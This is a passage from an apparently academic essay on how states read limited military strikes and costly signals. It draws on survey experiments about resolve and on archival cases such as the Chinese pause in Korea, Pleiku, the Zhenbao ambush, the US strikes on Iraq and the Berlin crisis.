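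The American respondents saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, contrary to the theory that audience costs make democracies' threats more credible. A group of elite decision makers in a smaller replication did too. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, cite a later experiment by Renshon and others in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea, whose respondents also thought autocracies much more likely to carry out threats to use force. The theory could still be right about what democracies do. But if foreign officials think as these respondents do, they may find an elected president's threat to sink the next gunboat less credible than the same threat from a dictator.

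These experiments leave out much of what makes a real crisis hard to interpret. Each respondent gets a short list of relevant facts, with none missing or disputed. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo themselves write, in a passage that Chubb and colleagues quote, that observers of real crises have "too many dots to connect". An experiment that tells respondents a country "backed down" can show that people use a record of retreat when they have one, but not that they would remember a real retreat or agree that it was one.

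The question about resolve also leaves out restraint, which the sender of a limited strike wants to convey too. The experiment supports the claim that costly signals help receivers tell a resolved state from an irresolute one. It doesn't show whether they help receivers tell a restrained state from an aggressive one, which is what the fearful receiver of the radar strike most needs to know.

### The same signal before different politicians

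The Israeli experiment by Yarhi-Milo and colleagues partly answers the usual objection to surveys, that the public does not conduct foreign policy. Its respondents were 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. According to Kertzer, 64 per cent of them had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, so some would have spent years reading reports about hostile neighbours.

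On average, these politicians responded to public threats and mobilisations much as the public did, but they differed widely in how credible they found the signals. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues traced this difference to the politicians' foreign policy dispositions rather than their military or political experience. Chubb and colleagues report that the disposition that mattered was military assertiveness, the belief that force works. It strongly predicted which kinds of signal a politician would accept as evidence of resolve.

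In formal models of costly signalling, the cost of a mobilisation doesn't depend on who observes it, and every receiver can see it. The Knesset results complicate this by suggesting that receivers' general views of how the world works affect how much weight they give the signal. In Bayesian terms, two ministers with the same prior could still disagree about the likelihoods. A sender that wanted to be understood would have to know who sat in the other cabinet, and its membership would keep changing with elections and reshuffles.

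It is less clear how reliable the finding is. Recruiting 89 legislators is impressive, but the sample is small once it is divided into groups. If an experimenter split them in half and compared how many in each group called a country resolved, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points. More elaborate designs are more precise, but the researchers then have to divide the sample again by disposition. The American conjoint experiment, with more than twenty times as many people, found almost no such variation, and its effects were unrelated to education or foreign policy preferences. Politicians may have firmer and more consistent views about force than the public, in which case both results are right. The pattern in the Knesset might also look weaker in a larger parliament.

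### Feelings about a particular country

Unlike participants in experiments about a fictional "Country A", people in real disputes have long-held opinions about the neighbour whose actions they are interpreting. Chubb and colleagues begin with a case from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China had warned of dire consequences, and after she left, it encircled the island with exercises and fired ballistic missiles into the sea around it. Many foreign observers took this as evidence that China was ready to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it was unwilling to carry out its threats.

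To test whether feelings about China might explain such differences, they surveyed 13,051 people in eleven countries online from April to September of that year. Respondents imagined an accidental collision in disputed waters between a Chinese government ship and one of their own country's ships that killed people on both sides. Indians and Kazakhs instead imagined a clash between border patrols, and only the Taiwanese considered an incident in the Taiwan Strait. In the scenario, a Chinese unit was demanding to arrest the other side's commander. Both governments had kept the standoff secret, and China had privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Respondents then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that China would use force even at the risk of war, that it would inflict serious economic punishment, and that it would eventually back down if their country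 refused the demand.

The average estimates were 64 per cent for force, 64 per cent for punishment and 47 per cent for backing down. Earlier in the survey, respondents had rated their feelings towards China on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table gives the average estimates, in per cent, for people with cold, neutral and warm feelings.

| Feelings towards China | Will use force | Will inflict economic punishment | Will back down |
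|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (0 to 40) | 68.1 | 66.8 | 41.1 |
| Neutral (41 to 59) | 60.5 | 60.9 | 46.7 |
| Warm (60 to 100) | 61.3 | 63.1 | 55.1 |

People who disliked China thought it more dangerous and more stubborn. The result could have gone the other way, with critics expecting China to retreat when confronted and admirers expecting it to do what it said. On force and punishment, almost all of the difference was between people who felt cold toward China and everyone else. Estimates that China would back down rose steadily with warmth toward it, with a 14-point gap between the coldest and warmest groups.

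Perceptions of China's strength mattered about as much as feelings toward China. With other characteristics held constant, each step up a seven-point scale of perceived Chinese military power was associated with a 1.9-point increase in the estimated chance that China would use force, or about 11 points across the whole scale. Each additional ten degrees of warmth toward China was associated with a 1.35-point decrease, or 13.5 points across the 100-degree scale. Material stakes had a smaller association. People in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, which claim no territory or resources in the South China Sea, rated Chinese force 3.7 points more likely than people in countries with claims did. We would expect this if they thought China cared more about the matter than their own governments did.

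The survey found no sign that China had earned a reputation for using force by fighting. China went to war with India in 1962 and used force against Vietnam in 1979 and 1988, and it has seized disputed positions from the Philippines since then. People in those three countries did not rate Chinese force as more likely than people elsewhere did. Nor did respondents expect economic punishment more than force, although China has punished many countries economically in recent years and has fought no large war for decades. These results seem at odds with the conjoint experiment, in which past behaviour mattered a good deal. Comparing three countries with eight provides very little evidence, and India's crisis was on land while most of the others were at sea. But the results may also differ because respondents in the experiment read about past behaviour just before answering, while those in the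 survey had to recall it and decide that it was relevant.

Chubb and colleagues could not randomly assign people's feelings toward China, so dislike of China may make it look more resolved, or people may dislike China because they already think it will stop at nothing. They suggest that the direction of causation may not matter much, since either way the people who see resolve are the hostile ones, and a state that succeeds in looking resolved will tend to entrench opposition to compromise. But it does matter to a state deciding how hard to strike. If a show of resolve creates hostility, a heavier strike will make a settlement harder. If hostility only affects how people see the strike, a heavier one need not add to it, and a lighter one might not help.

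On average, the people who felt coldest towards China were the least likely to expect it to give way. Dislike therefore does not usually seem to take the form of contempt, as it often does in accounts of failed deterrence. The people who expected China to give way liked it, and some of them may have meant that it was reasonable. These averages could still hide a minority who disliked China and expected it to back down. Respondents who agreed more strongly that military strength is the best way to keep the peace were slightly more likely to expect China to back down, but no more likely than others to expect it to use force.

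### Reassuring people who expect the worst

If hostile people readily see resolve, they may be slow to see restraint. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) tested this in *The Price of Peace* by describing to members of the American public a foreign state that sends a costly signal of reassurance. They expected the signal's effect to depend on the audience, because people accept information that fits their beliefs and look for faults in information that does not.

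Their results showed that a costly reassurance had less effect on the people who most needed it. Doves, who already thought that other states could be trusted, became more trusting, while hawks changed their minds less, so the signal left the two groups further apart. A government that sends its landing ships away may therefore reassure the members of the opposing cabinet who never expected an invasion but have little effect on those who did.

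Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism. A widening gap does not prove it, however, because unbiased people's beliefs can also move apart when measured in percentage points. Suppose a dove gives a 50 per cent chance that the other state is peaceful and a hawk gives 10 per cent, and both agree that a peaceful state is three times as likely as an aggressive one to withdraw its ships. If the ships withdraw, Bayes' rule raises the dove's estimate to 75 per cent and the hawk's to 25. The gap grows from 40 points to 50, even though both took the evidence fully into account. The gap would shrink if the dove began at 90 per cent and the hawk at 50, because their estimates would rise to 96 and 75. To show bias, an experimenter has to compare the change in each person's odds, or vary the signal and see whether people who liked the first version apply a stricter standard to the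 second.

The distinction affects the sender's choice of remedy. A hawk who updates correctly from a low starting point will be persuaded by enough reassurances of the same kind. One who started at 10 per cent would reach 75 per cent after two more withdrawals as informative as the first. But if the hawk finds a new reason to dismiss each withdrawal, the sender will have given up its landing ships without persuading him.

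People also value an offer less when an adversary makes it, an effect called reactive devaluation. In an early experiment, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues asked Americans in the street about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the interviewer attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 44 per cent when the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of that drop is sensible, since an adversary probably sees some benefit to itself in a plan it proposes. But a limited strike often comes with an offer, such as an announcement that the matter is closed, and the receiver is likely to discount that offer because it comes from the attacker.

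### Whether a cabinet does better than its members

A government might avoid some of these errors by deciding in groups, where advisers can challenge one another and one person's mistake may cancel another's. This depends on whether they share the same mistakes. Suppose a nervous captain from a neighbouring country fires at a patrol ship without orders, and five advisers independently judge whether the neighbour did it on purpose. If each has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly calling the shot deliberate, a majority will do so only 32 per cent of the time. If a common bias raises each adviser's chance of error to 60 per cent, the majority will be wrong 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single adviser.

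In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested three biases that push people towards more aggressive policies. These were reactive devaluation, the intentionality bias (the tendency to see an accident or a subordinate's initiative as a deliberate act of the leadership), and the willingness to gamble when facing a loss, as when a government that has lost a radar station risks war rather than accept the loss. In three large experiments, they compared people deciding alone with people deciding in small groups.

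The groups were as biased as the individuals. Some groups had a leader who decided after hearing the others, and some decided as equals, but neither arrangement reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as uniform ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Critics have long objected that individual errors might disappear in committee, so these results help scholars who want to explain the behaviour of states by the psychology of individuals. They also give a state that uses limited force less reason to expect that group deliberation on the other side will correct a misreading.

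The participants were strangers who met for one task. A real cabinet has staff who can find out whether the captain had orders, and its members know one another's weaknesses. They also have careers to protect, so a minister may hesitate to call an attack on the country an accident. The experiment cannot show which of these influences is stronger. A related study by Wayne and others, summarised by Chubb and colleagues, found that groups tended to give higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did. If the same is true of cabinets, deliberation may make a government less likely to mistake a light strike for weakness, but no less likely to mistake it for the start of an invasion.

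The intentionality bias is a particular danger for calibrated force, because the limits on that force are meant to convey the message. Suppose the sender chooses the radar station because it believes nobody is inside, but a repair crew is there and three people die. The sender knows that it did not mean to kill anyone and expects the receiver to allow for bad luck. Receivers with this bias will take the deaths as part of the message, and consulting five people who share the bias instead of one will not help. Respondents to the survey about China could not make this mistake, because they read at the start of the description that the collision was an accident.

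### Experiments in which somebody attacks

Most experiments on resolve use threats, mobilisations or a record of past crises. Very few subject participants to an attack, and fewer still vary the attack. In the finger game the force was real and its size changed, but the players had no reason to wonder what their partners wanted.

Two experiments resemble the radar strike more closely. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which teams of national security professionals lost either a drone or a crewed aircraft to hostile fire, in otherwise similar circumstances. The teams that lost a drone retaliated less severely. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an attack on the United States to American respondents, varying whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means but keeping the damage the same. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force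 after a cyberattack.

Both results are somewhat reassuring for the sender. The war games suggest that attacking an empty building is less provocative than attacking a manned one. The survey supports Schelling's view that people distinguish between kinds of weapon as well as amounts of damage. But both measure how strongly people want to retaliate, and a mild response can come from several different beliefs. A team that lost a drone may have thought that the other side was showing restraint. It may equally have thought that the other side was hostile but that a drone was not worth a war. In that case, the choice of target limited the retaliation without conveying anything about the sender's intentions.

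To test whether people can recognize restraint, an experimenter would have to describe the same provocation to every participant and vary the size of the response. Both before and after learning of the response, participants would have to judge separately how likely the responding side is to fight if challenged and how likely it is to attack again unprovoked.

Such an experiment would need about 480 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a difference of nine percentage points in yes-or-no answers about whether participants expected an attack. Nine points is the most that the light strike moved any belief in the radar example. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many cabinet ministers. With a sample of 89 politicians, a strike would probably have to be too heavy to count as restrained before it produced a clear result.

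## What archives show about how receivers read limited force

Cabinet ministers rarely take part in experiments, but they leave minutes, telegrams and memoirs. Where these survive from more than one side, historians can compare what a sender meant by a limited use of force with what the receiver thought it meant. They can do this, at least in part, for Chinese attacks in Korea in 1950, a raid on an American base in Vietnam in 1965, a Chinese ambush of Soviet border guards in 1969 and American strikes on Iraq in the 1990s. These cases are all less clear-cut than the radar strike. China apparently wanted its attacks in Korea to be misunderstood, and the raid in Vietnam may not have been meant as a message.

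### The Chinese pause in Korea

By late October 1950, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur had driven the North Korean army most of the way to the Chinese border. Chinese troops attacked the UN forces on 25 October, mauled several South Korean regiments and an American one, and had broken off by 6 November. The offensive "ended as mysteriously as it had begun", according to a history published by the CIA (1988). A U.S. Army account describes the Chinese units vanishing into the hills.

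MacArthur concluded that China was weak, though he could have supposed that it had made its point and would now wait, or that it was preparing something larger. According to ARSOF History's *Streamer*, he thought that the Chinese could not launch an all-out offensive, especially with the North Korean army in ruins, and that only an advance would give him "an accurate measure of enemy strength". Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, adds that the Americans took the Chinese withdrawal as a sign of defeat, although the Chinese had won nearly every battle.

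MacArthur's intelligence staff had given him grounds for a different view. According to the army history on Korean War Online, they warned on 10 November of a Chinese build-up near the Changjin and Pujon reservoirs that seriously threatened the American corps in the east. Five days later they put an offensive first in their list of the enemy's most likely moves, ahead of reinforcement, guerrilla warfare and defence. MacArthur may have found their reports puzzling and contradictory, according to the same history.

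The staff had also badly undercounted the Chinese. When MacArthur's troops advanced in late November, the staff's charts showed 12 Chinese divisions, but 30 attacked. If there had been only 12, with about 10,000 men each, the UN force would have been nearly three times as large, and MacArthur's interpretation of the pause would have been fairly reasonable. But the Chinese outnumbered his forces, which retreated hundreds of kilometres.

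On 3 October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some Western scholars later wondered whether China's November pause in the fighting was a second warning, meant to give Washington time to stop now that China had shown it would fight.

Chinese sources suggest that China's show of weakness was a trap. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese troops, recalled in his memoirs that he had deliberately appeared weak to encourage the enemy's arrogance and draw them in. Other Chinese officers recalled releasing about a hundred prisoners after telling them that the Chinese were short of food and going home. In the resulting rout, the enemy "fled south in panic", Peng writes in *The Red Army Resists America*, an excerpt from the memoirs. He credits the campaign with laying the foundation of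 victory.

Peng wrote much of his account while imprisoned by his own party, so he had reason to present his decisions as far-sighted. His men carried only three days' food and were exhausted after a week of fighting, so they would have had to stop whatever he was planning. But he could still take advantage of the pause, and the false story told to the prisoners was convincing partly because so much of it was true.

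China's intentions may also have changed. In mid-October, Mao Zedong was considering a defensive line in the mountains and proposed leaving the Americans alone for six months if they did not attack it. Historians disagree about whether he would have kept to this plan if MacArthur had halted further south. By late November, though, the pause resembled the feigned weakness that Slantchev modelled, rather than a failed attempt to convey restraint. MacArthur concluded that the Chinese force was weak, as Peng had intended.

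### Pleiku and the missing order

In the early hours of 7 February 1965, Viet Cong raiders attacked an American barracks and helicopter base at Pleiku, in the highlands of South Vietnam. They killed eight Americans and wounded more than a hundred. McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, was in Saigon that night, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was in Hanoi. Officials in Washington doubted that this was a coincidence. They took the raid as a deliberate challenge from the North Vietnamese leadership, and American aircraft bombed barracks in the North within a day. After another attack killed 23 Americans at Qui Nhon, President Johnson approved a sustained bombing campaign, which began in March.

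In June 1997, former officials from both sides of the Vietnam War met in Hanoi to discuss it. General Dang Vu Hiep, who had served in the highlands, told the Americans that a local commander had attacked Pleiku on his own initiative, without orders from Hanoi, and that the attackers had not known about either visitor. If he was right, Washington showed the intentionality bias by treating the raid as a signal from Hanoi. Schelling's argument that an act shows somebody in authority ordered it would also have failed in the war to which he applied it.

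Hiep's account is plausible. Raiders usually scouted a base for weeks, and the two visits had become public only days before. But two years after the countries had restored relations, a Vietnamese general had little reason to tell his guests that the Politburo had ordered the killing of their countrymen. The guests were not neutral either. Shipler (1997), who reported on the conference for the *New York Times Magazine*, writes that Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, had come more to prove his thesis of missed opportunities than to test it. A raid without orders from Hanoi fitted that thesis well.

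Even if Hiep was entirely truthful, Hanoi had some responsibility for the raid. Its leaders had ordered heavier attacks in the South that winter, hoping to break the Saigon army before the Americans could intervene in strength. A commander who chose the target and date himself was still carrying out that policy. Washington was therefore right about Hanoi's general aims but probably wrong to see a particular meaning in this raid.

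The mistake may not have changed much, because Bundy and McNamara had already told Johnson on 27 January that the existing policy would end in defeat and that they favoured using more force. Bundy later compared Pleikus to streetcars, meaning that another would soon have come along. The raid affected when the bombing began and how Johnson justified it, but even a full confession from the local commander would probably not have prevented the bombing. Washington had not intended the reprisals as a message to Kosygin, but he was still in Hanoi when the bombs fell, and by most accounts he took them as an affront.

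### The ambush at Zhenbao

Zhenbao is a small, uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, on the then-disputed border between China and the Soviet Union. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed the ice on the night of 1 March 1969 and hid in foxholes on the island. The next morning, 20 or 30 others marched towards it in plain view, shouting slogans. When Soviet guards came to send them away, as they usually did, the front row of Chinese scattered and the row behind opened fire. The men in the foxholes then joined in. The Soviets counted 31 dead. In earlier disputes, border guards had used sticks and water hoses, and very rarely guns.

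Gerson argues that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had been reinforcing the border and in August 1968 had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. The Chinese planned the ambush as a limited operation. The General Staff chose an island to which China had a strong claim, and told the troops to strike suddenly, avoid entanglement, withdraw after winning and bring back proof, such as captured weapons. Zhou told the regional commander that China was justified but also needed to show restraint, because it did not want to expand a local war.

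The Soviet leaders did not see this restraint. They told their East German allies that the attack had "far-reaching objectives" and was part of Mao's effort to turn China against the socialist countries. Some of this was propaganda, but Gerson thinks they were alarmed. If China would attack a much stronger power, they could not tell what it might do next. They may also have worried that Beijing doubted their willingness to risk a larger war. Mao wanted to show Moscow that China was unafraid, and the Soviet leaders could have taken this to mean that China thought they were cowards.

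On 15 March the two sides fought again at Zhenbao. The evidence is incomplete, but most scholars think the Soviets started this battle. They used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, about 10,000 artillery rounds, and a rocket launcher that they had never used in combat. Mao reportedly then told his forces to stop fighting. But the ambush had not made the border safer for China. Goldstein's *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001) reports that between 1969 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 18 to 20 divisions in its Far East, while China added two near the border.

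Mao does not seem to have understood how frightening China looked. On the day of the second battle, he told colleagues that the Soviets knew China would not invade, "as it is so cold there", according to a document translated by Chen and Wilson in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese, and the defence minister argued for a massive nuclear attack. Shevchenko was writing for American readers and may have embellished, but two former Soviet military intelligence officers also told Goldstein that Soviet commanders had feared China's numbers.

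### Why Mao ordered it

Goldstein interviewed 11 Russian and 7 Chinese specialists and found a consensus on both sides that China had planned the ambush. This consensus has not settled who was to blame for the conflict. Kozylov's *The Depiction of the 1969 Sino-Soviet Border Incident* finds that Chinese researchers have remained mostly critical of the Soviet role.

Mao's motive is harder to establish. Goldstein doubts that Mao was trying to deter an invasion, because China had about 47 divisions in its border regions and the Soviets had 22 on their side. He also does not think that the invasion of Czechoslovakia revealed anything new about the Soviets, who had been intervening in eastern Europe for years. In his view, Mao needed a foreign enemy to reunite a country divided by the Cultural Revolution, his campaign of political upheaval. The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong, whom Goldstein interviewed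 and quotes, also attributes the clashes mainly to Mao's efforts to mobilise the country. Yang found a record of Mao saying that letting the Soviets in would help with this.

Gerson, following the political scientist Taylor Fravel, objects that China had been in turmoil for years but escalated on the border only once, in a relatively calm month.

Anger about Soviet patrols explains the timing of China's preparations better than fear of an invasion or a wish to unite the party congress. China's military leadership first ordered preparations for such an attack in January 1968, after a clash on another island had killed four Chinese. This was seven months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia and 15 months before the congress. The troops did not attack that year because the Soviet patrols became less frequent. Mao may still have had several reasons for approving the revived plan in 1969.

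How badly Moscow misread the attack depends on which account is right. In March, Moscow accused Mao of staging it to distract people from trouble at home, which is close to what Goldstein and Yang believe. If they are right, Moscow understood his motive fairly well. Either way, its fear of a larger Chinese attack was mistaken, because Mao did not want a bigger war.

### How Beijing read the Soviet reply

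After the second battle, Moscow combined threats with offers to negotiate. It broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the range of its nuclear rockets, and on 21 March Kosygin tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him.

At first the Chinese leaders thought Moscow was bluffing. On 3 April, Zhou told Mao that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength". Gerson cites this as evidence that Beijing did not expect a major war, and suggests that the offers to talk made Beijing more confident that it could delay. But in the document translated by Chen and Wilson, Zhou was referring only to what Soviet border troops were doing and demanding during the party congress, not to nuclear threats. Still, he also proposed letting the Soviet guns fire for a few days and then suddenly inflicting heavy casualties, just before the party published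 its main congress report. He would hardly have suggested this if he had expected a nuclear war.

By September, Beijing had changed its mind and was taking the Soviet threat seriously. Soviet troops had carried out a large ambush on 13 August, and two weeks later the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments about an attack on China's nuclear sites. Gerson thinks these inquiries made the threat credible when the broadcasts had not, because a government would be unlikely to raise such a plan with others unless it was serious. China began preparing for war and agreed to talk.

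The prospect of talks made the Chinese leaders more suspicious. When Kosygin flew to Beijing on 11 September, they feared that his aircraft would be full of commandos, a trick the Soviets had used in Czechoslovakia, but it carried only Kosygin and his delegation. The Chinese later noticed from the minutes that he had never expressly ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior officials had met him when he returned home, and inferred that he had not been speaking for his government. They decided that the visit had been a "smokescreen", like Japan's diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

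They next expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. Airport workers put obstacles on the runways, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, suggested emptying a reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets could not blow up the dam. Zhou opposed this because it would have flooded dozens of communities. When the day passed quietly, the leaders took the absence of an attack as proof that one was coming. They now expected it around 20 October, when the border talks were to begin.

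By Bayes' rule, the quiet day should have made China's leaders at least slightly less sure that an attack was coming. Instead, Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou, and on 18 October Lin issued an order that put China's nuclear missiles on alert, the only time this has happened. The Soviet delegation landed without incident and the negotiations began.

Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders wanted to frighten China into negotiating and succeeded, but they frightened it so much that it distrusted the negotiations. China had some reason for this distrust, since Kosygin had left the nuclear question open. Much of the detail about October comes from the memoirs of Lin's secretary and his air force commander, who wrote after Lin had died in disgrace. They may have exaggerated or softened his part in the panic, but Mao's departure from the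 capital suggests that Lin was not the only one afraid.

### What Saddam Hussein learned from restraint

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left its president, Saddam Hussein, in power. American forces struck Iraq several times over the following decade. In June 1993 they fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in response to a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush. In September 1996, after Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish city of Irbil, American forces attacked Iraqi air defences. In December 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, American and British forces bombed the country for four days.

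The Clinton administration presented each operation as a limited response to a particular act, but the connection was not always obvious. In 1996 Iraq's offence was in the north and the United States punished it in the south, although Schelling had argued that a reprisal should be clearly connected to the offence. The purpose of the 1998 bombing is still in dispute. Officials said they wanted to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes, but the bombing also hit the security services and the Republican Guard, which one might target to weaken the regime itself. Clinton's critics pointed out that the House of Representatives was about to vote on his impeachment.

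American forces captured a vast quantity of Iraqi government records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's private meetings. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001*, by Woods, Palkki and colleagues, draws on these recordings. Unlike memoirs, the recordings capture what people said before they knew the outcome, though the speakers may have guarded their words because Saddam was listening.

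The records provide better evidence of what Saddam Hussein learned from the 1991 war than of how he interpreted each later strike. When his senior officers reviewed that war, he corrected them and declared it a victory. Kevin Woods, who led the research, said in DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime* that Saddam considered standing up to 33 nations a great victory. The coalition had stopped because it had freed Kuwait and did not want to occupy Iraq, but Saddam credited himself with surviving. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010), a study based on captured documents, argues that such lessons influenced his decisions on the eve of the 2003 invasion.

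The most direct evidence about the later strikes is testimony. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam after his capture, said in 2008 that Saddam had expected something like the four days of bombing in 1998, which he had survived. An account in OODA Loop (2004) describes a secret Pentagon report on the interrogations of other captured Iraqis. According to that report, Saddam believed that a "casualty averse" White House would order only a bombing campaign that Iraq could withstand, so he positioned his army to crush uprisings instead of stopping an invasion.

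The captured officers had good reason to blame Saddam for their defeat, but his choice makes sense given the uprisings that followed the 1991 war. They came closer to ending his rule than any American raid, and by his own count he lost control of every province but one.

Saddam may not have misread the strikes of the 1990s. He was right that Clinton did not want to invade, but he wrongly expected the same restraint from another president after the attacks of September 2001. Jervis had asked whether a reputation belongs to a leader or to a country, and Saddam seems to have thought the reputation for restraint belonged to the United States rather than to Clinton. He also attributed American restraint to a fear of casualties, when it had depended at least partly on how much Washington thought was at stake.

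Saddam may also have judged a strike more by its effect on public opinion than by the damage it did. A Wilson Center article based on internal Iraqi files reports that he considered the ability to manipulate the masses the most important force in international politics. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021), which uses Iraqi, American and UN records, describes how his government publicised the suffering caused by the war and sanctions "in cinematic detail" to divide the United States from its partners. Iraqi sources described widespread destruction in a war that Americans remembered as clean and precise. A leader who thought this way might not have seen a raid as much of a punishment if it left his army intact and gave him destruction to publicise.

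### The cases that historians do not study

Historians study these cases because something went wrong. If the Soviet Union had accepted its losses at Zhenbao and withdrawn its patrols, few people would have heard of the island. Something similar may have happened in 1968, when Soviet patrols became less frequent after the clash that killed four Chinese. Histories of the conflict give those quiet months little space. The Soviet signalling that failed in 1969 may also have partly succeeded, since Mao told his troops to stop fighting after the Soviet attack of 15 March, which was presumably part of what Moscow wanted.

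Jervis's warning about studying only wars applies here too. If receivers misread half of all limited strikes, and misreading has no effect on the likelihood of war, a historian who studies ten strikes that led to war will still find about five misreadings. The historian can probably also tell a convincing story about how each one caused a war.

The evidence is also uneven. Many of the Soviet leadership's papers on 1969 are still closed, so Gerson has to infer much of its reasoning from what it did and what it told its allies. Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but people who write them tend to claim that they planned their successes and that their provocations were accidental. Peng's trap and Hiep's independent commander both fit this pattern, although either story could be true. A remark recorded at the time is usually better evidence. When Mao said that the Soviets knew China would not invade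 such a cold country, he had no reason to think that anyone would later compare his remark with what the Soviets feared.

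## What comparisons across many crises show about restraint and reputation

Researchers have to compare many crises and messages, including those that led to nothing, to learn how often receivers misread signals and whether restraint usually damages a state's reputation for resolve. A few famous failures are not enough to answer either question.

### How often receivers misread signals

Casler and Jost (2025) call communication between states successful when the receiver infers the meaning the sender intended. In principle, a researcher could collect the messages from a sample of crises and count how many met this standard. The best-known attempt is Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), which compares crises from 1898 to 1973. Receivers in those crises did not always understand messages as the senders meant them.

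Any percentage from such a count is hard to interpret, because a speech containing five warnings could be counted as one message or five. The researcher also has to know what the sender meant, and a signal that nobody noticed may leave no trace in the receiver's files. *One-Sided Crises in the International System* (Hewitt and Wilkenfeld, 1999) examines cases in which one state believed it was in a crisis but its main adversary did not. The adversary in such a case may have sent no message, so a count of messages would miss the misreading.

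The rate of misreading probably also changes during a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) see some indication that the early stages are the most volatile, because each side often does not yet know how the other will see its actions or where the other's red lines are. If so, the target is more likely to misread the first limited strike than the fifth.

Even an accurate count would not show how much harm the misreadings did. The political scientist Arthur Stein criticised Snyder and Diesing for assuming that a misperception changes what an actor does, according to the notes on his 1982 article in adambrown.info's *When misperception matters*. A mistaken belief about the sender makes no difference to the decision of a government that would fight anyway. Stein also argued that misperception can produce cooperation, as it would if the receiver of the radar strike overestimated the sender's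 resolve and kept its gunboats in port. The sample would omit that case because nobody would consider it a crisis.

### What reached the White House over Berlin

Documents can more easily show which signals changed a receiver's mind. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was trying to force Western troops out of West Berlin. The documents came from the State Department, the White House and a CIA service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. The two researchers used statistical learning to build weekly measures of what the Soviets and East Germans said in public and in private, and of how resolved the White House thought Moscow was.

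Katagiri and Min found that material acts influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Neither kind of statement made much difference compared with the acts. This contradicts the theory of audience costs, which implies that public statements should be at least as credible as acts, and that private statements should be the least credible because a leader can abandon them without embarrassment.

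Their explanation is that public statements are easily missed among so many others. The CIA service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin in those years, many of them meant for several audiences. The people they were supposed to impress were also busy with other matters. Of the 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 included explicit discussion of Germany or Berlin. A private letter could be clearer because it was written for only one reader.

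In the radar case, this suggests that the receiver's president will hear about the strike but may hardly notice the spokesman's announcement that the matter is closed. The sender would do better to put its reassurance in a private letter. However, Katagiri and Min measured how much a signal influenced the White House, not whether the White House understood it. They also studied only one receiver in one long crisis.

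A military signal can be noticed and still be misunderstood. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly threatened to impose a ceasefire alone if the United States would not help. The Nixon administration put its forces on worldwide alert to show resolve. According to Katagiri and Min, Brezhnev did not intend to fight and expected the Americans to see through his rhetoric. The alert perplexed the Politburo. Many members concluded that Nixon wanted to distract the public from Watergate, and others did not realise how serious the alert was. The Politburo would probably have mobilised more forces if Brezhnev had not opposed doing so.

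### Senders that garble their own messages

Casler and Jost argue that a message may already be wrong when it leaves the sender's capital, because officials change a leader's meaning as they draft and deliver it. They call this transmission noise. Most researchers who study misreading look for the mistake in the receiver instead. Transmission noise is worse where the rules keep leaders and officials apart than where the two routinely meet and exchange information.

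Casler and Jost test this on India, which reformed its foreign policy institutions between its war with China in 1962 and its war with Pakistan in 1965. Using archives from six countries, they examine how well officials conveyed the messages their leaders wanted to send. India's signals were noisy in 1962, and they argue that this led Beijing to inaccurate assessments that helped bring on the war. India's messages to Pakistan in 1965 were much clearer, although Pakistan's institutions were poorly suited to understanding them. The two governments reached an agreement at Tashkent the following year.

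Comparing two wars fought by the same country rules out many other explanations, such as the difference between democracies and dictatorships. But India also had a new prime minister and a different adversary in 1965, and two wars are a small sample. The finding still matters for anyone who counts misreadings. If the sender's navy tells journalists that the radar strike was "only the beginning" while its foreign ministry says the matter is closed, a receiver that expects more attacks has made a reasonable judgement about a muddled message.

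### Why a low rate of misreading may not be reassuring

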